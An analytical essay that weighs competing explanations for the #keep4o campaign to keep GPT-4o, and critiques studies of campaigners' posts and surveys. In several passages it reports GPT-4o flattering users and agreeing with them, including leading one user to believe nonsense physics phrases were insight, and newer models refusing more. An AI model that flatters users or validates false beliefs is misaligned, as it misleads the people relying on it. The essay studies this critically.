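The last result counts against the view that people only want flattery. The companion in that scenario has become less exclusive, but nothing suggests that it gives fewer compliments. Exclusivity matters in a relationship and shouldn't matter to someone who just enjoys praise, although praise may mean less if 600 other people hear the same thing. The coldness experiment is less informative, because people presumably assumed that a cold companion would stop praising them as well. All these people were also only imagining a loss, and they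 might react differently to a real one.

A common alternative to the flattery explanation is that users want continuity. In *Emotional Dependency and Parasocial Grief*, Alcívar Ponce, Zambrano Vélez and colleagues (2026) reviewed 14 studies of companions that changed or disappeared, and found that distress tended to go with a sense that the companion was no longer the same one. They caution that these are associations, and that most of the evidence is users' own accounts from interviews and forums.

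The continuity these users want can't be only continuity of memory. The user with the AI family expected GPT-5 to keep every memory and still expected to lose the whole family. For her, and presumably for the user who wrote about Rui, the model had to keep responding in the same way. Flattery was part of how GPT-4o responded, so someone who wants it back unchanged is also asking for the flattery, whether or not she cares about it. When two of the people Lee and colleagues interviewed explained what had made GPT-4o special, they mentioned its sense of humour and its spontaneity, neither of which is flattery.

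Users may also fight to keep a model because they feel listened to. The public-health researcher Linnea Laestadius and her colleagues read nearly 600 Reddit posts from 2017 to 2021 about Replika and mental health. According to Scientific American, several of the writers preferred Replika to their friends because it listened and didn't judge. The app could not yet draw on sophisticated language models, so people evidently valued a listener far less eloquent than GPT-4o. Still, not judging is close to validation, since a listener that never judges won't tell users when their writing is ordinary.

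The best evidence that attachment can survive without much flattery comes from people whose companions became less flattering. One respondent to Lee and colleagues' survey was pleased that, after the change to GPT-5, "he's no longer mindlessly sycophantic". Another found the new replies "not overblown which is far better". The first still says "he", so the companion had apparently survived the change and improved. Others in the study remembered a time when a companion "called out" something they did as a milestone in the relationship. They generally found a companion more authentic when it disagreed.

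These are only a few remarks from a survey with 43 usable responses. The researchers recruited from companion communities, which people may leave when an update ruins the relationship. Users who value disagreement may also still care about praise, since compliments are more convincing from someone who sometimes objects. In *Intimacy as Service, Harm as Externality*, two participants called AI companions "yes men" and said that they had to ask explicitly for criticism. These two, at least, recognized the flattery and tried to get less of it.

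What people say they value also depends on what they are talking about. Anina Lampret, the former family therapist, told The Wall Street Journal that her companion made her feel affirmed and understood. In interviews by Lee and colleagues, in which she took part under her own name, she listed humour and reflection among the traits she preferred in a companion. She may well have wanted these as well as affirmation and understanding.

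Flattery could also matter at the start of a relationship and much less later. Someone might keep talking to GPT-4o because it praises her stories, and after a year care about the companion for its own sake. She would then turn down a new model that flattered her just as much, and might not mind if her companion flattered her less. Researchers would have to follow users from their first conversations to find out how often this happens, but these studies all began with people who already had a companion or had just lost one.

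## The view that campaigners are defending a better writer and a dependable tool

Some people who want GPT-4o back say they lost a tool they worked with, and that critics are wrong to describe them as grieving. In *Feedback on Deprecation of ChatGPT-4o Feb 17, 2026 API Endpoint*, a thread on OpenAI's developer forum, a subscriber who writes stories with the model objected to Altman's talk of "conversational warmth" and said the real issue was "functions missing from the 5's", meaning the GPT-5 models. Most such complaints are about the quality of GPT-4o's writing or the trouble of rebuilding work around a different model.

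### What writers say GPT-4o did better

The subscriber's stories involve a man called Sam and his ex, Emily. According to the subscriber, GPT-4o remembered Emily from months of earlier chats, while the newer models ignored what ChatGPT had stored about her. GPT-4o would describe the breeze in Sam's hair where a newer model wrote only that he stood in a field. The subscriber wanted "friction where it counts", but when Sam and Emily quarrelled, the newer models tried to end the scene, or had their own character apologise and say the user's character was right, however badly the user's character had behaved.

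This complaint about too much agreement is some evidence against the view that campaigners miss flattery, but doesn't refute it. A writer could want a convincing quarrel in a story and still enjoy being complimented on plotting it.

Other users missed GPT-4o's improvisation. TechRadar's *ChatGPT users are still fuming about GPT-5’s downgrades* quotes one who said that in brainstorming it "could keep up with me perfectly". The user said GPT-4o explored one idea in depth, then another, and then connected them, while GPT-5 got stuck on the first. In the forum thread *Gpt-5 is even more imbalanced compare with 4*, a user found GPT-5 clearer and faster but said it sometimes missed complicated relationships between characters and no longer extended scenes as before. Willison (2025), in *The surprise deprecation of GPT-4o for ChatGPT consumers*, quotes a commenter who used GPT-4o for roleplay and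 long collaborative work and said that "not all of us need a pro coding model".

In *Behavior regression in GPT-4o narrative and psychological depth (Oct 2025)*, one subscriber scored GPT-4o's fiction from 0 to 2 on seven qualities, including subtext, rhythm and inner voice, and reported that the total had dropped from 14 to 4 within days. But she scored the samples herself, knowing which was which. The first Spanish passage she posted shows someone with a clenched jaw making a threat, while the second shows two people sitting down at a table, a scene with less subtext to find. ChatGPT was also routing some conversations to GPT-5 by then, so GPT-5 may have written the later sample.

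A critic in the thread suggested that what she called "psychological depth" was really "psychological warmth". She replied that she wanted characters whose feelings, bodies and moral conflicts fitted together, not emotional validation.

Writers also used GPT-4o as an editor. A novelist in the February thread praised its grasp of character psychology and called the newer models "a cage" for dark or adult themes. Praise for its editing is harder to check than praise for scenes it wrote, which other people can read and judge. If it tells a novelist that her themes are richly layered, she may value the remark because it is perceptive or because it is a compliment, and nobody can tell which without reading the manuscript.

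A user can mistake flattery for competence. In the same thread, someone working on theoretical physics wrote that no other model could keep up, and that GPT-4o helped them "regulate entropy" and "hold paradox without collapse". A developer replied that these phrases were nonsense the model had led the user to believe. If the developer was right, the user was sincerely praising GPT-4o's ability when it had mostly been agreeing with them.

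The clearest case of a user who simply wants good fiction is the one who started the thread *GPT-4o is superior to GPT-5 when it comes to creative writing*. This user liked GPT-5's lighter censorship but found its stories less creative, and asked OpenAI either to keep GPT-4o or to give GPT-5 the same qualities: "I just want good quality creative writing, whether it's GPT-4o or 5". Someone attached to GPT-4o itself would be unlikely to offer to give it up. But the user also explains that depression had taken away their ability to write, and that the stories, which nobody else reads, complement therapy. The user needs the stories partly for emotional reasons and would still accept them from any model that writes well.

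### Did GPT-4o write better?

Reviewers who compared the models in August 2025 disagreed about their writing. Android Authority found that GPT-5 lacked GPT-4o's creative writing ability. Platformer called GPT-5 "clearly superior" to OpenAI's earlier models at creative writing. The newsletter AI Sidequest noticed a flatter tone but no difference in writing quality. These are individual impressions, and the reviewers presumably knew which model they were reading.

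Campaigners and reviewers may also have been reading different models. "GPT-5" in ChatGPT covered a fast version and a slower one that reasons before it answers, and the software often chose between them. Descript, an audio and video editing software company, ran a word test of creativity ten times on each model and counted the different words produced. GPT-4o produced 48, the fast GPT-5 38, and the reasoning version 54. Listing words is very different from writing a novel, but someone who wrote stories in the default chat could have been using a less inventive model than GPT-4o, while a reviewer who selected the reasoning version got a more inventive one. AI Sidequest reported a rumour that only the reasoning version had received the improvements in writing.

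OpenAI has admitted that GPT-5.2 wrote worse than the older GPT-4.5. At a developer event in January 2026, someone told Sam Altman that users found GPT-5.2's prose "unwieldy" and "hard to read". According to Search Engine Journal's *Sam Altman Says OpenAI “Screwed Up” GPT-5.2 Writing Quality*, he answered, "I think we just screwed that up", and explained that the company had put most of its effort into reasoning and coding. The admission doesn't establish that GPT-4o wrote better, but it makes complaints about prose harder to dismiss as nostalgia. In the same month, OpenAI listed "stronger support for creative ideation" in GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2 among the improvements that allowed it to retire GPT-4o.

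*Towards Human-Level Book-Writing Capability* (2026) offers a hypothesis about why a more capable model might write worse fiction. Developers train general assistants to be helpful, but fiction often has to keep questions open and delay their resolution. An assistant that has learned to settle matters would probably settle Sam and Emily's quarrel too. The researchers' own model, built for fiction, beat GPT-5.5 on all seven of their storytelling measures and scored best on four of them in a comparison that also included Claude Opus 4.8. They didn't test GPT-4o. It was also a general assistant, so their hypothesis could explain its appeal only if OpenAI had trained it less heavily than its successors for this kind of helpfulness.

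They also argue that language models can't reliably distinguish good writing from bad, which rules out the easiest way to settle the dispute, having a model judge the writing. Human readers' judgments vary with their training. *Readers Prefer Outputs of AI Trained on Copyrighted Books* (2025) compared passages by expert writers and by AI models, using 28 readers with graduate training in creative writing and 516 general readers with a college education. When the models worked from prompts alone, the trained readers showed a roughly eightfold preference for the human writing, while the general readers preferred the AI's. The general readers also barely agreed with one another about writing quality. Their kappa, a measure of agreement, was 0.08, where 0 is the level expected by chance, compared with 0.41 for the trained readers.

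A campaigner who says that GPT-4o writes better and a user who prefers GPT-5 may both be right about their own tastes. OpenAI can't satisfy the campaigner just by releasing a model whose writing most readers prefer, because her taste may differ from theirs.

A user of Google's Gemini complained in a forum post titled *Feedback* that version 2.5 had wit and "understood subtext", while version 3.1 was "more compliant than creative". Companies may be making their models more obedient but worse at writing fiction, or people may like the prose of whichever model they learned to write with. A blind comparison by readers who had never used either model would help to distinguish these explanations.

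### What breaks when a model changes

Someone who uses a model every day learns its habits and writes prompts to suit them. Suppose GPT-4o describes too much, so a novelist ends each prompt with "keep it spare". A terser model follows the same instruction and returns three bare sentences. The new model may be the better writer, but the prompt was correcting a fault it doesn't have. The novelist has to find out which of her instructions still help, perhaps with half a book already written in the old model's style.

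Lai found campaigners who described this as work that OpenAI had wiped out. One, who used GPT-4o as a partner in a creative business, called its removal without notice "a huge blow". In the thread *OpenAI is taking GPT-4o away from me despite promising they wouldn't*, a French-speaking user, whose post was translated by GPT-5, asked above all for "time and tools to adapt" and mourned the loss of a controlled framework to create in. Another forum user, in *Request for transparency + model choice after removal of GPT-4o*, wanted advance notice and documentation of how safety changes affect a model's tone. This user said the request was about a tool people use every day and that they didn't expect a relationship from it.

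An unexpected change can break a developer's product. A developer opened the February thread by complaining that the proposed replacements refused more requests, used a narrower vocabulary and structured their answers less predictably. Another developer replied that three dated versions of GPT-4o were still available through the API. A third participant answered that these didn't behave like chatgpt-4o-latest, the version people knew from ChatGPT.

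Campaigners use "stability" to mean two different things. Someone who needs a model to behave the same way next year should choose a dated version. ChatGPT's own GPT-4o was never stable in that sense, because OpenAI kept updating it, most notoriously in April 2025. People who insist on chatgpt-4o-latest instead want OpenAI to freeze a particular way of behaving that they already like. They value stability, but that can't explain why they chose that version.

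The argument is weaker against ordinary subscribers. The API takes some skill to use and doesn't come with the ChatGPT memories that kept Emily in the story, so a dated version there was not much help to someone who had only used the app. OpenAI has since announced an end date for those versions too.

The 4o Resonance Library, a collection of user testimonials, extends the argument from stability by calling GPT-4o infrastructure. It compares the model's removal to the 2023 collapse of a stretch of Interstate 95 in Philadelphia, which crews reopened in 12 days. Nobody, it points out, accused the drivers of depending too much on the road. That is a fair reply to people who treat all reliance as a disorder. But the drivers would have accepted a new and better road, whereas many campaigners reject every replacement OpenAI has offered.

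The library's founder, a medical copywriter called Valerie, collected 722 testimonials in about nine weeks with a 15-question form promoted on X, Reddit and Discord. By May 2026 the #Keep4o Community counted more than 1,300. Contributors describe finished novels, growing businesses and doctoral exams passed with distinction. Others credit GPT-4o with the remission of irritable bowel syndrome after five years, but a testimonial can't establish that the model was the cause. The site invites stories from people whose work, health or education GPT-4o "transformed", so the collection can't show how often the model was useless or harmful.

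Valerie credits GPT-4o with both kinds of benefit, saying it saved more than 20 hours of work a week and helped end nine years of health anxiety. The library presents GPT-4o as something professional writers depend on. But other models were good enough for at least this site, since Valerie used Claude to refine its copy and Gemini to design its technical systems.

### How critics treated practical complaints

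Campaigners often complain that nobody believes their practical reasons. *Your 5 is Not My 4o* (Lin, 2025), a short ethnography from Heidelberg University, supports that complaint. Lin, a doctoral student in religious studies, followed the dispute on X, Reddit and the Chinese platform Xiaohongshu during its first week. Many users criticised GPT-5's general performance or the loss of choice between models, but Altman and GPT-5's supporters seemed to attribute the criticism mainly to emotional attachment. Supporters measured progress by skill at coding, and described the critics as people who used ChatGPT "only for conversation rather than real work".

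By that standard, a novelist can't have a legitimate complaint about quality. In the October forum thread, the critic likewise suggested that depth meant warmth, then argued that GPT-5 beat GPT-4o on all benchmarks. That answers a complaint about subtext only if the benchmarks measure subtext.

Lin is a little hard on Altman, who conceded that users had depended on the older models in their workflows. Altman's remark about a "yes man" was probably about earlier changes, though Lin treats it as a response to the backlash. Lin also accepts users' screenshots as evidence that GPT-4o "simply did a better job", but people tend to post the comparisons that support their case.

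Lin defends the practical complaints but calls the personal history between users and their chatbots the more significant reason GPT-4o was irreplaceable. Lin gives no counts, but Lai, who coded posts, also found practical reasons much less often than attachment. Critics may have been right that attachment motivated many campaigners, but wrong to assume it motivated anyone who complained about the writing.

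### The survey of GPT-4o as an accessibility aid

In *GPT-4o Community Impact Survey*, the campaigners Duchesne and Xu (2025) tried to show that GPT-4o met a need which newer models don't. They asked users how the model had helped them and what they would lose without it. They advertised the survey from 4 December 2025 under the #keep4o hashtag and on the Reddit forum r/chatgptcomplaints, and analysed the responses they received over the next ten days. They excluded people who failed checks on attention or experience with the models, which left 645 respondents. They addressed the report to OpenAI and to the justice departments of California and Delaware.

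Of the 549 respondents who had used GPT-4o, 359 reported a disability, illness or mental health condition, and many reported several. Among users with such conditions, 38% called the model a significant accessibility aid and another 27% called it critical or essential. Of the 78 autistic users who answered a separate question, 90% said the model worked as a "cognitive bridge", which Duchesne and Xu describe as stable, predictable patterns that help people process information, regulate themselves and deal with others.

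Autistic users also described how the model spared them the effort of masking, or hiding autistic traits. The most common answer, given by 87%, was that they could communicate naturally without "translating". A smaller majority, 54%, cited predictable interaction, the least common of the four benefits in the report. Being understood seems to have mattered more to these users than GPT-4o's consistency.

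Since August, 51% of respondents also reported obstacles in study, work or social tasks, and 48% reported delaying or abandoning important projects. Among 421 current users, 92% had encountered routing when sharing personal experiences or feelings, 80% when seeking advice or support, and 71% during creative writing.

Since 92% and 71% add up to 163%, at least 63% of current users must have been routed both when they talked about their feelings and when they wrote creatively. In this sample, then, the people who confided in GPT-4o and the people who wrote fiction with it were largely the same, so most of these respondents don't fit a division of campaigners into writers and people with chatbot companions.

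The survey is much weaker as evidence of how well GPT-4o worked. Duchesne and Xu disclose that they belong to the #keep4o community and use the model as an aid themselves. The respondents chose to take part and came from places where people gather to defend GPT-4o or complain about ChatGPT, and Duchesne and Xu warn against generalising to average users. The #Keep4o Community was less careful in its May proposal, where "65% of GPT-4o users sampled with disabilities or conditions" became 65% of "users with disabilities".

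The question about the cognitive bridge also had a lopsided scale. The only positive answers were that the model helped "significantly" or "essentially", so users it helped a little had to exaggerate the benefit or deny it. Duchesne and Xu acknowledge this and note that autistic respondents chose lower levels of help elsewhere in the survey.

Respondents rated their wellbeing and functioning from 1 to 10 for the periods before GPT-4o, during stable access to it, and after August 2025. Users with conditions reported an average gain of 4.1 points during stable access and an equal loss afterwards. Users without conditions reported gaining about 3. But everyone gave all three ratings in December, looking back. Someone who believes that GPT-4o rescued her and that OpenAI then took it away will remember a low, a high and another low, even if she would have rated those periods differently at the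 time.

Duchesne and Xu compare the benefit of GPT-4o to that of antidepressants, but the comparison fails. They found that users' reliance on the model explained 8.4% of the variation in how much they said their lives had improved. Adding hours of use, age, gender and country raised the share explained to 12.1%. Antidepressant trials compare people who took the drug with people who took a placebo. Everyone in the survey analysis used GPT-4o, so it could only compare those who relied on it heavily with those who relied on it less. Anyone who loved the model would also tend to give high answers about both their reliance on it and how much their lives had improved.

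The finding that other models couldn't replace GPT-4o has a similar weakness, because it comes from current users and people who find a good alternative tend to leave. Of current users with conditions, 90% had looked for an alternative, and about 95% of those who looked had not found an adequate one. Among those who had left ChatGPT, 34% of people who had used it mainly for accessibility found a suitable alternative, as did 49% of the others.

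Duchesne and Xu do not report asking about flattery, praise or how often GPT-4o agreed with people. Because other models failed to help, they infer that the aid may depend on "uninterrupted continuity". But the newer models would also have failed if users had benefited from flattery and these models flattered them less, or if they were worse at understanding users.

Duchesne and Xu sent a second questionnaire on 2 February 2026, four days after OpenAI announced the retirement. They sent it only to people with conditions who had already called GPT-4o an aid, and half of them, 110 people, replied. All 80 who reported trying GPT-5.2 as a replacement said it didn't meet their accessibility needs. Three-quarters of respondents said their human connections had improved while they had stable access, and one person said theirs had got worse. The movement's claim that 75% of users gained human connection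 comes from these 110 people. When asked about alternatives to routing, 94% said they would sign a waiver taking responsibility for their own use.

### Practical help by emotional means

People outside the campaign also say that chatbots can be accessibility aids. The American Foundation for the Blind's *The AI Quagmire* (2026), based on a survey of 1,070 American AI users with disabilities and 665 without, describes AI as potentially helpful for turning pictures or audio into text, and text into speech. This supports the claim that AI can help disabled users, but not the claim that only GPT-4o can meet their needs.

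Tone matters to most of the help that GPT-4o's defenders describe, whereas it hardly matters when a model reads a menu aloud to a blind diner. Of 62 people in Duchesne and Xu's survey who used the voice mode, 34 found voice essential for cognitive processing, while 6 used it because motor or visual limitations made text difficult. For someone who panics before phone calls, a patient and friendly conversation may be what enables them to make the call, so the warmth is how the aid works. Someone who calls GPT-4o an accessibility aid may therefore have an emotional motive and still get real practical help from it.

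It doesn't settle whether the help involved flattery either. Encouragement that helps someone make a phone call isn't sycophantic just because it is pleasant. If the model then tells her the call went brilliantly when she forgot to ask about the bill, it is flattering her and also failing as an aid, because she won't know to ring back. She would probably feel better after both replies, and might well give them the same score on a questionnaire.

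## The view that campaigners are defending the right to choose

In the forum thread *Complaints about secretly switching models*, a ChatGPT user told OpenAI that they were "fully capable of accepting GPT-5". They objected because GPT-5 had been answering their messages while the screen still showed "GPT-4o". They asked OpenAI to label its models clearly and let people switch between them manually.

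On this view, campaigners are angry mainly because OpenAI overruled them. In August 2025 it removed eight models from ChatGPT at once, with no transition period. According to Willison, one of the company's goals for GPT-5 was to get rid of the confusing menu of models, so it took the choice away deliberately. Altman promised "plenty of notice" but users got fifteen days, and Turley justified routing emotional conversations to other models by saying they would handle them "with extra care", as Willison records. When OpenAI announced GPT-4o's retirement, it also promised a version of ChatGPT built on "treating adults like adults", which may have annoyed subscribers whose messages it had been rerouting for their own good.

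Lai quotes one campaigner who wrote, "We paid for model choices, not a single forced funnel," and another who compared OpenAI to a "tyrant parent" who yanks away a child's plate.

Some people who had no particular interest in GPT-4o objected too. TechRadar reported that routing frustrated subscribers who had chosen GPT-5. The #Keep4o Community cites Duchesne and Xu's survey, in which 97% of former ChatGPT users gave routing as a reason for leaving and 80% gave it as the main reason. They left while subscribers could still select GPT-4o, so its final removal can't have driven them away. But routing also changed the replies they got, and they may have minded that more than the loss of control.

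### Lai's test of lost choice

Lai tried to measure whether losing a choice turned personal grievances into a protest about rights. Software searched 1,482 posts for listed words and phrases, and scored each post from 0 to 3 for its language about lost choice. A phrase that only implied the loss, such as "suddenly changed", scored 1. "Can't choose" scored 2, and language of force, such as "forced" or "dictated", scored 3. The software also classed words like "democracy", "consent" and "user control" as rights-based protest, and words like "grief", "soul" and "friend" as relational protest. A post could contain both.

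Rights-based protest appeared in 23 of the 83 posts with any language about lost choice (27.7%) and in 209 of the 1,399 other posts (14.9%). It was therefore nearly twice as common in posts that mentioned lost choice (risk ratio 1.85). At the lower rate, about 12 of the 83 posts would have contained rights-based protest, so the difference is about eleven posts.

The effect also comes entirely from posts with the most forceful language. Of the 31 posts that scored 3, 16 (51.6%) contained rights-based protest. Only 7 of the 52 that scored 1 or 2 did (13.5%), slightly less than the rate among posts with no language about lost choice. With 31 posts, the true rate for forceful language could plausibly be anywhere from about 35% to 68%, and Lai calls the jump suggestive rather than definitive. Even that range assumes that the posts are independent, but the ten busiest accounts wrote 28% of all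 the posts in the study, so a few people might have written many of the 16.

Forceful language and rights-based protest, which Lai compares, are also close in meaning. Lai kept the word lists separate to avoid circularity, but gives "removed without consent" as an example of the first and "consent" as an example of the second. Someone who writes that OpenAI forced a model on her is already close to complaining about her rights. The association may partly reflect two ways of making the same complaint.

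Relational protest appeared in 19.3% of posts that mentioned lost choice and 13.4% of those that didn't, a ratio of 1.44. The difference could be due to chance, because the 95% confidence interval runs from 0.91 to 2.28 and so includes 1, which would mean no difference. Lai concludes that lost choice is linked specifically to protest about rights. But the interval for rights-based protest, 1.28 to 2.68, overlaps so much with the interval for relational protest that the two ratios may not really differ. The contrast is clearer in the 31 forceful posts, only four of which contained relational protest, but relying on it makes the conclusion depend on those 31 posts again.

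Lai's better evidence for the choice view comes from a check on the software. Two people also read and scored all the posts, and the software found only about a tenth of the posts in which they saw some loss of choice. The figures from this check imply that the readers saw it in about 660 posts (45%) and saw an explicit or forceful complaint about it in about 340 (23%). Hundreds of posts about lost choice therefore ended up in the comparison group, so the ratio of 1.85 is unreliable and could be too high or too low. But if nearly a quarter of the posts complained outright about losing a choice, the complaint was almost as common as attachment, which Lai found in about 27%.

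### Reactance

Lai suggests that forceful language and talk of rights go together because of reactance, the urge to resist when someone threatens or removes a freedom. The psychologist Jack Brehm proposed the theory in 1966. People can restore the freedom directly by getting what they were denied. *Beyond Healthiness*, a study of food labels, also describes an indirect way, which is to like the forbidden thing more and the alternatives less.

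Mazis (1975), in *Antipollution Measures and Psychological Reactance Theory*, tested this when a local law banned phosphate detergents. Housewives who could no longer buy these detergents thought more highly of them than a comparison group did. Among the women affected, those who had to give up their preferred brand had a lower opinion of phosphate-free detergent's effectiveness than those who could keep theirs. Detergent doesn't flatter its users, so people can evidently come to like a product more just because it was taken away.

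If the same thing happened in August 2025, GPT-4o would have seemed better after its removal than before, and GPT-5 would have seemed worse than it was. This may explain some of the campaigners' praise for GPT-4o's prose and kindness. Reactance would also help explain why so few people, by OpenAI's disputed count, chose GPT-4o once they had it back, since someone who mainly wanted the option might seldom use it.

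Reactance explains less well why the campaign lasted. Neuroscience News' *Resistance to New Rules Fades Once They’re in Place* covers research in which people objected to a policy less after it took effect, because they thought less about what they personally stood to lose. Supporters of GPT-4o were still making proposals to OpenAI in May 2026, three months after the final removal, and again in October. OpenAI may have renewed the resentment each time it took something away, through the first removal, the routing and the retirement. Consistent with this, posting rose around these events and declined afterwards. But the people who continued after most others had stopped probably had motives besides resentment.

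### What the posts demanded

Wu counted demands in a much larger set of #keep4o posts, from August 2025 to March 2026, and found that 27,560 posts contained at least one. A post could contain up to three kinds of demand, so the shares add up to more than 100%.

| Demand | Posts | Share of posts making a demand |
|---|---|---|
| Platform accountability, such as an explanation or apology | 12,748 | 46.26% |
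| Restored or continued access to GPT-4o | 11,613 | 42.14% |
| An end to interventions in the model's behaviour, such as routing | 5,746 | 20.85% |
| User autonomy, such as the right to choose or refuse a model | 5,463 | 19.82% |
| An end to stigmatising users | 3,563 | 12.93% |
| Rights and welfare of people or AI | 3,371 | 12.23% |
| Fair transition and replacement | 3,203 | 11.62% |
| Long-term preservation or independent use | 976 | 3.54% |
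| Compensation or another specific remedy | 311 | 1.13% |

User autonomy, the demand that corresponds to the right to choose, appeared in about a fifth of these posts. The most common demand was accountability. Wu counted a post as demanding accountability if its writer held that OpenAI owed people something definite, such as notice, disclosure or an acknowledgement of harm. This demand seems to support the view that campaigners object to how OpenAI treated them, but it is not the same as a demand for choice, since someone mourning a companion can want an apology as much as someone who resents losing the choice of models.

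The table probably also understates how many people wanted GPT-4o back. Wu ignored hashtags when sorting demands, so "OpenAI owes us an explanation #keep4o" would count only as a demand for accountability. Wu therefore counted 58% of the posts that made a demand as not asking for access to the model, although all of them included a hashtag calling for it. Wu has not yet tested whether other coders would sort the demands the same way.

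Half of the posts that demanded autonomy gave a reason based on users' rights. Only 15% of the posts that opposed interventions in the model's behaviour did so, while 39% argued that the substitutes were inadequate and 30% praised GPT-4o's way of responding. People who objected to routing therefore complained more often about the replies they got than about being overruled, which makes their anger weaker evidence for the choice view than it looks. Posts that asked for access to GPT-4o cited rights as often as they cited trust or a relationship (24.7% each).

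Campaigners often mention that they are paying customers, but hardly any asked for a refund or some other remedy (311 posts did). If they mainly felt cheated as customers, more would presumably have asked.

### Why this model?

The lack of notice might explain why users protested, but it doesn't explain why their movement took its name from GPT-4o. Users of GPT-4.1, GPT-4.5 and o3 lost their models on the same day as GPT-4o users in August 2025, with as little warning. In February 2026, OpenAI withdrew two versions of GPT-5 from ChatGPT along with GPT-4o. Users of these other models had the same right to choose as GPT-4o users.

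The campaign focuses on GPT-4o partly because far more people used it, as it had been the default for so long. Platformer also mentions users who felt bereft without o3, a reasoning model, and one petition asked OpenAI to preserve its older GPT models in general. But the #Keep4o Community's May 2026 proposal asked for only one model, despite its general title, "Community-Driven Model Preservation". A campaign only about choice would more naturally ask for a rule covering every model.

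Such a rule would also have to set limits on the right. Customers can reasonably expect a company to tell them which model is answering and to keep its promises about notice. A right to keep using a particular model indefinitely is much harder to defend, because someone has to pay for the computing power. When Altman restored the older models in August, he limited GPT-4.5 to Pro subscribers because it "costs a lot of GPUs", the chips that run it. Campaigners who offer to pay extra for GPT-4o at least acknowledge this cost.

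People also seldom fight for a choice they have no use for. Someone who protests because she can't select GPT-4o presumably had some reason to select it, perhaps its prose, company or compliments. Being overruled could then explain why she protests and why she talks about rights, but not what she liked about the model.

### Objections to stigma

About one in eight of the posts that made a demand objected to how people describe GPT-4o's users. Wu put a post in this category if it rejected portrayals of users as addicted, delusional, victims of sycophancy or fake accounts.

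This complaint is closely related to the one about choice, because a company that regards a preference as a symptom can feel justified in overriding it. According to the #Keep4o Community, 81% of the people who used the model for accessibility said that ChatGPT's guardrails had made them feel shamed or disempowered, while only 3% said the guardrails had led them to reach out to other people, as intended. These are the campaign's own figures, from people it recruited. Still, someone who wanted to talk about a bad week could understandably resent being switched to a more cautious model.

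Of the posts that objected to stigma, 38% cited trust or a relationship with GPT-4o, and 16% cited users' rights. Many of these campaigners acknowledged their attachment and defended it as legitimate.

Someone could accept that the campaigners like flattery and still think that OpenAI should let them have it. Adults often choose things that aren't good for them, and a company that respects their choices doesn't usually ask for a respectable motive. This is an argument about what OpenAI should do, and it isn't evidence that people campaigned for the sake of choice. It is also weaker if flattery affects their judgement about whether to keep using the model.

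### Is the talk of rights a cover for something else?

Critics mock people who grieve for a chatbot, so campaigners have an incentive to say they are defending consumer rights. The #Keep4o Community seems to feel this pressure. In its May case file, it stressed that 44% of the posts with a clear theme were about OpenAI's power and decisions, "not personal attachment, but institutional accountability". It also reported that the most common reason for keeping GPT-4o was a trusted relationship.

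The user who was willing to accept GPT-5 also combined attachment with talk of rights. The same letter describes "a profound trust and emotional bond" with GPT-4o and calls it a betrayal to swap a model's "soul" while keeping its name. Even the letter's main demand, the "right to know who I'm talking to", treats the model as someone. The letter is open about the attachment, so the user doesn't seem to be hiding it behind talk of rights. They apparently think the bond gives them a right to be told which model they are talking to.

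Wu's count offers some evidence that rights are a reason in themselves. Of the 6,691 posts that argued from users' rights or fair treatment, 34.14% gave no other reason, a higher share than for any other major reason. Only 10.7% of the posts praising GPT-4o's way of responding gave no other reason. Another 1,896 of the rights posts added only a broader appeal to ethics or the public good. Together, these two groups mean that more than 60% of the rights posts mentioned neither a relationship with GPT-4o nor anything it did well.

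This counts against the idea that people merely add talk of rights to a complaint about losing a friend. But a campaigner who wanted to hide her attachment would also leave it out of her post, and Wu says the study covers the reasons people state in public, not their motives. A better test would be whether the same people object when OpenAI withdraws a model they dislike, but posts collected under a hashtag that names GPT-4o can't show that.

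## What the posts say when they are counted

Individual posts show that some campaigners mourned a companion, some missed an editor and some resented being overruled, but not how common each reaction was. To find out, researchers have sorted posts into defined categories and counted them. Lai categorized 1,482 posts from the campaign's first nine days, and Wu worked with 61,846 from its first eight months. Both found more posts about a relationship with GPT-4o than about practical help from it. The figures depend heavily on what each category includes, and neither researcher had a category for flattery.

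### How Lai and Wu collected their posts

Lai collected English-language posts from X with the hashtag #keep4o, dated 6 to 14 August 2025, a period that covers the first removal of GPT-4o and its return for paying users. The sample includes 598 replies, nearly half of them addressed to Altman or OpenAI's account, so many people were writing directly to those who could bring the model back. Two people read and coded every post.

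Wu collected original posts from August 2025 to March 2026, excluding replies and quote posts. The posts are in 38 languages, and posting peaked around the final removal in February. There were too many posts to code by hand, so Wu wrote definitions for the categories and had GPT-4o mini, a smaller relative of GPT-4o, apply them.

Both researchers counted posts, so people who posted more had more influence on the results. Lai's sample comes from 381 accounts. More than half of them posted only once, while the ten most active wrote 28.1% of the posts and one account wrote 79. If all 79 were about grief, they would add five percentage points to the share of posts about grief. Wu's posts come from 6,270 accounts, with an average of almost ten posts each, but the average isn't enough to tell whether a few hundred people wrote most of them.

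### What Lai's 13% and 27% consist of

Lai used ten codes in two groups, and a post could have more than one code. By Lai's count, 192 posts (13%) had a code for instrumental dependency, 402 (27%) had a code for relational attachment, and 93 had both. These percentages are shares of posts, so they don't show how many people had lost a tool or a friend. The Decoder's *New research suggests AI model updates are now "significant social events" involving real mourning* summarised the study as finding that users experienced the loss "the way people grieve a deceased friend". Even by Lai's count, that could describe only about a quarter of the posts.

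The individual codes give a different picture from the two totals.

| Code | What the post expresses | Group | Published count | Posts both coders marked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Personal Relevance | Feeling valued, confident, validated or understood | Instrumental | 143 | 40 |
| Parasocial Bonding | A one-sided emotional connection | Instrumental | 325 | 194 |
| Productivity Boost and Task Automation | Getting more done, including creative work | Instrumental | 55 | 32 |
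| Over-reliance for Decision-Making | Letting the model decide | Instrumental | 1 | 0 |
| Private Life Sharing | Confiding in the model | Relational | 19 | 8 |
| Companionship Attribution | Treating the model as a companion | Relational | 334 | 215 |
| Social Isolation Mitigation | Relief from loneliness | Relational | 110 | 95 |
| Social Life Enhancement | Feeling more socially connected | Relational | 2 | 1 |
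| Reverse Tool Perception | Seeing the model as more than a tool and expecting it to understand | Relational | 489 | 426 |
| Interpersonal Substitution | Needing other people less | Relational | 27 | 23 |

The last column is calculated from Lai's published agreement figures. For Personal Relevance, the first coder marked 143 posts and the second about 64, a total of 207 marks. Subtracting the 127 posts that only one of them marked leaves 80 marks, two for each of the 40 posts that both marked. Lai describes the published counts as posts on which both coders agreed, but they match the first coder's counts.

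The two group totals don't fit the table. Parasocial Bonding has 325 posts, more than the 192 reported for the whole instrumental group, and Reverse Tool Perception has 489, more than the 402 reported for the whole relational group. The totals also conflict with Lai's statement that 611 posts had at least one code, because 192 plus 402, minus the 93 posts in both groups, is 501.

All these numbers would be consistent if Lai left Parasocial Bonding and Reverse Tool Perception out of the totals. The other three instrumental codes add up to 199, which comes to 192 posts if a few posts had two of the codes. The missing 110 posts would then be those with only one or both of the omitted codes.

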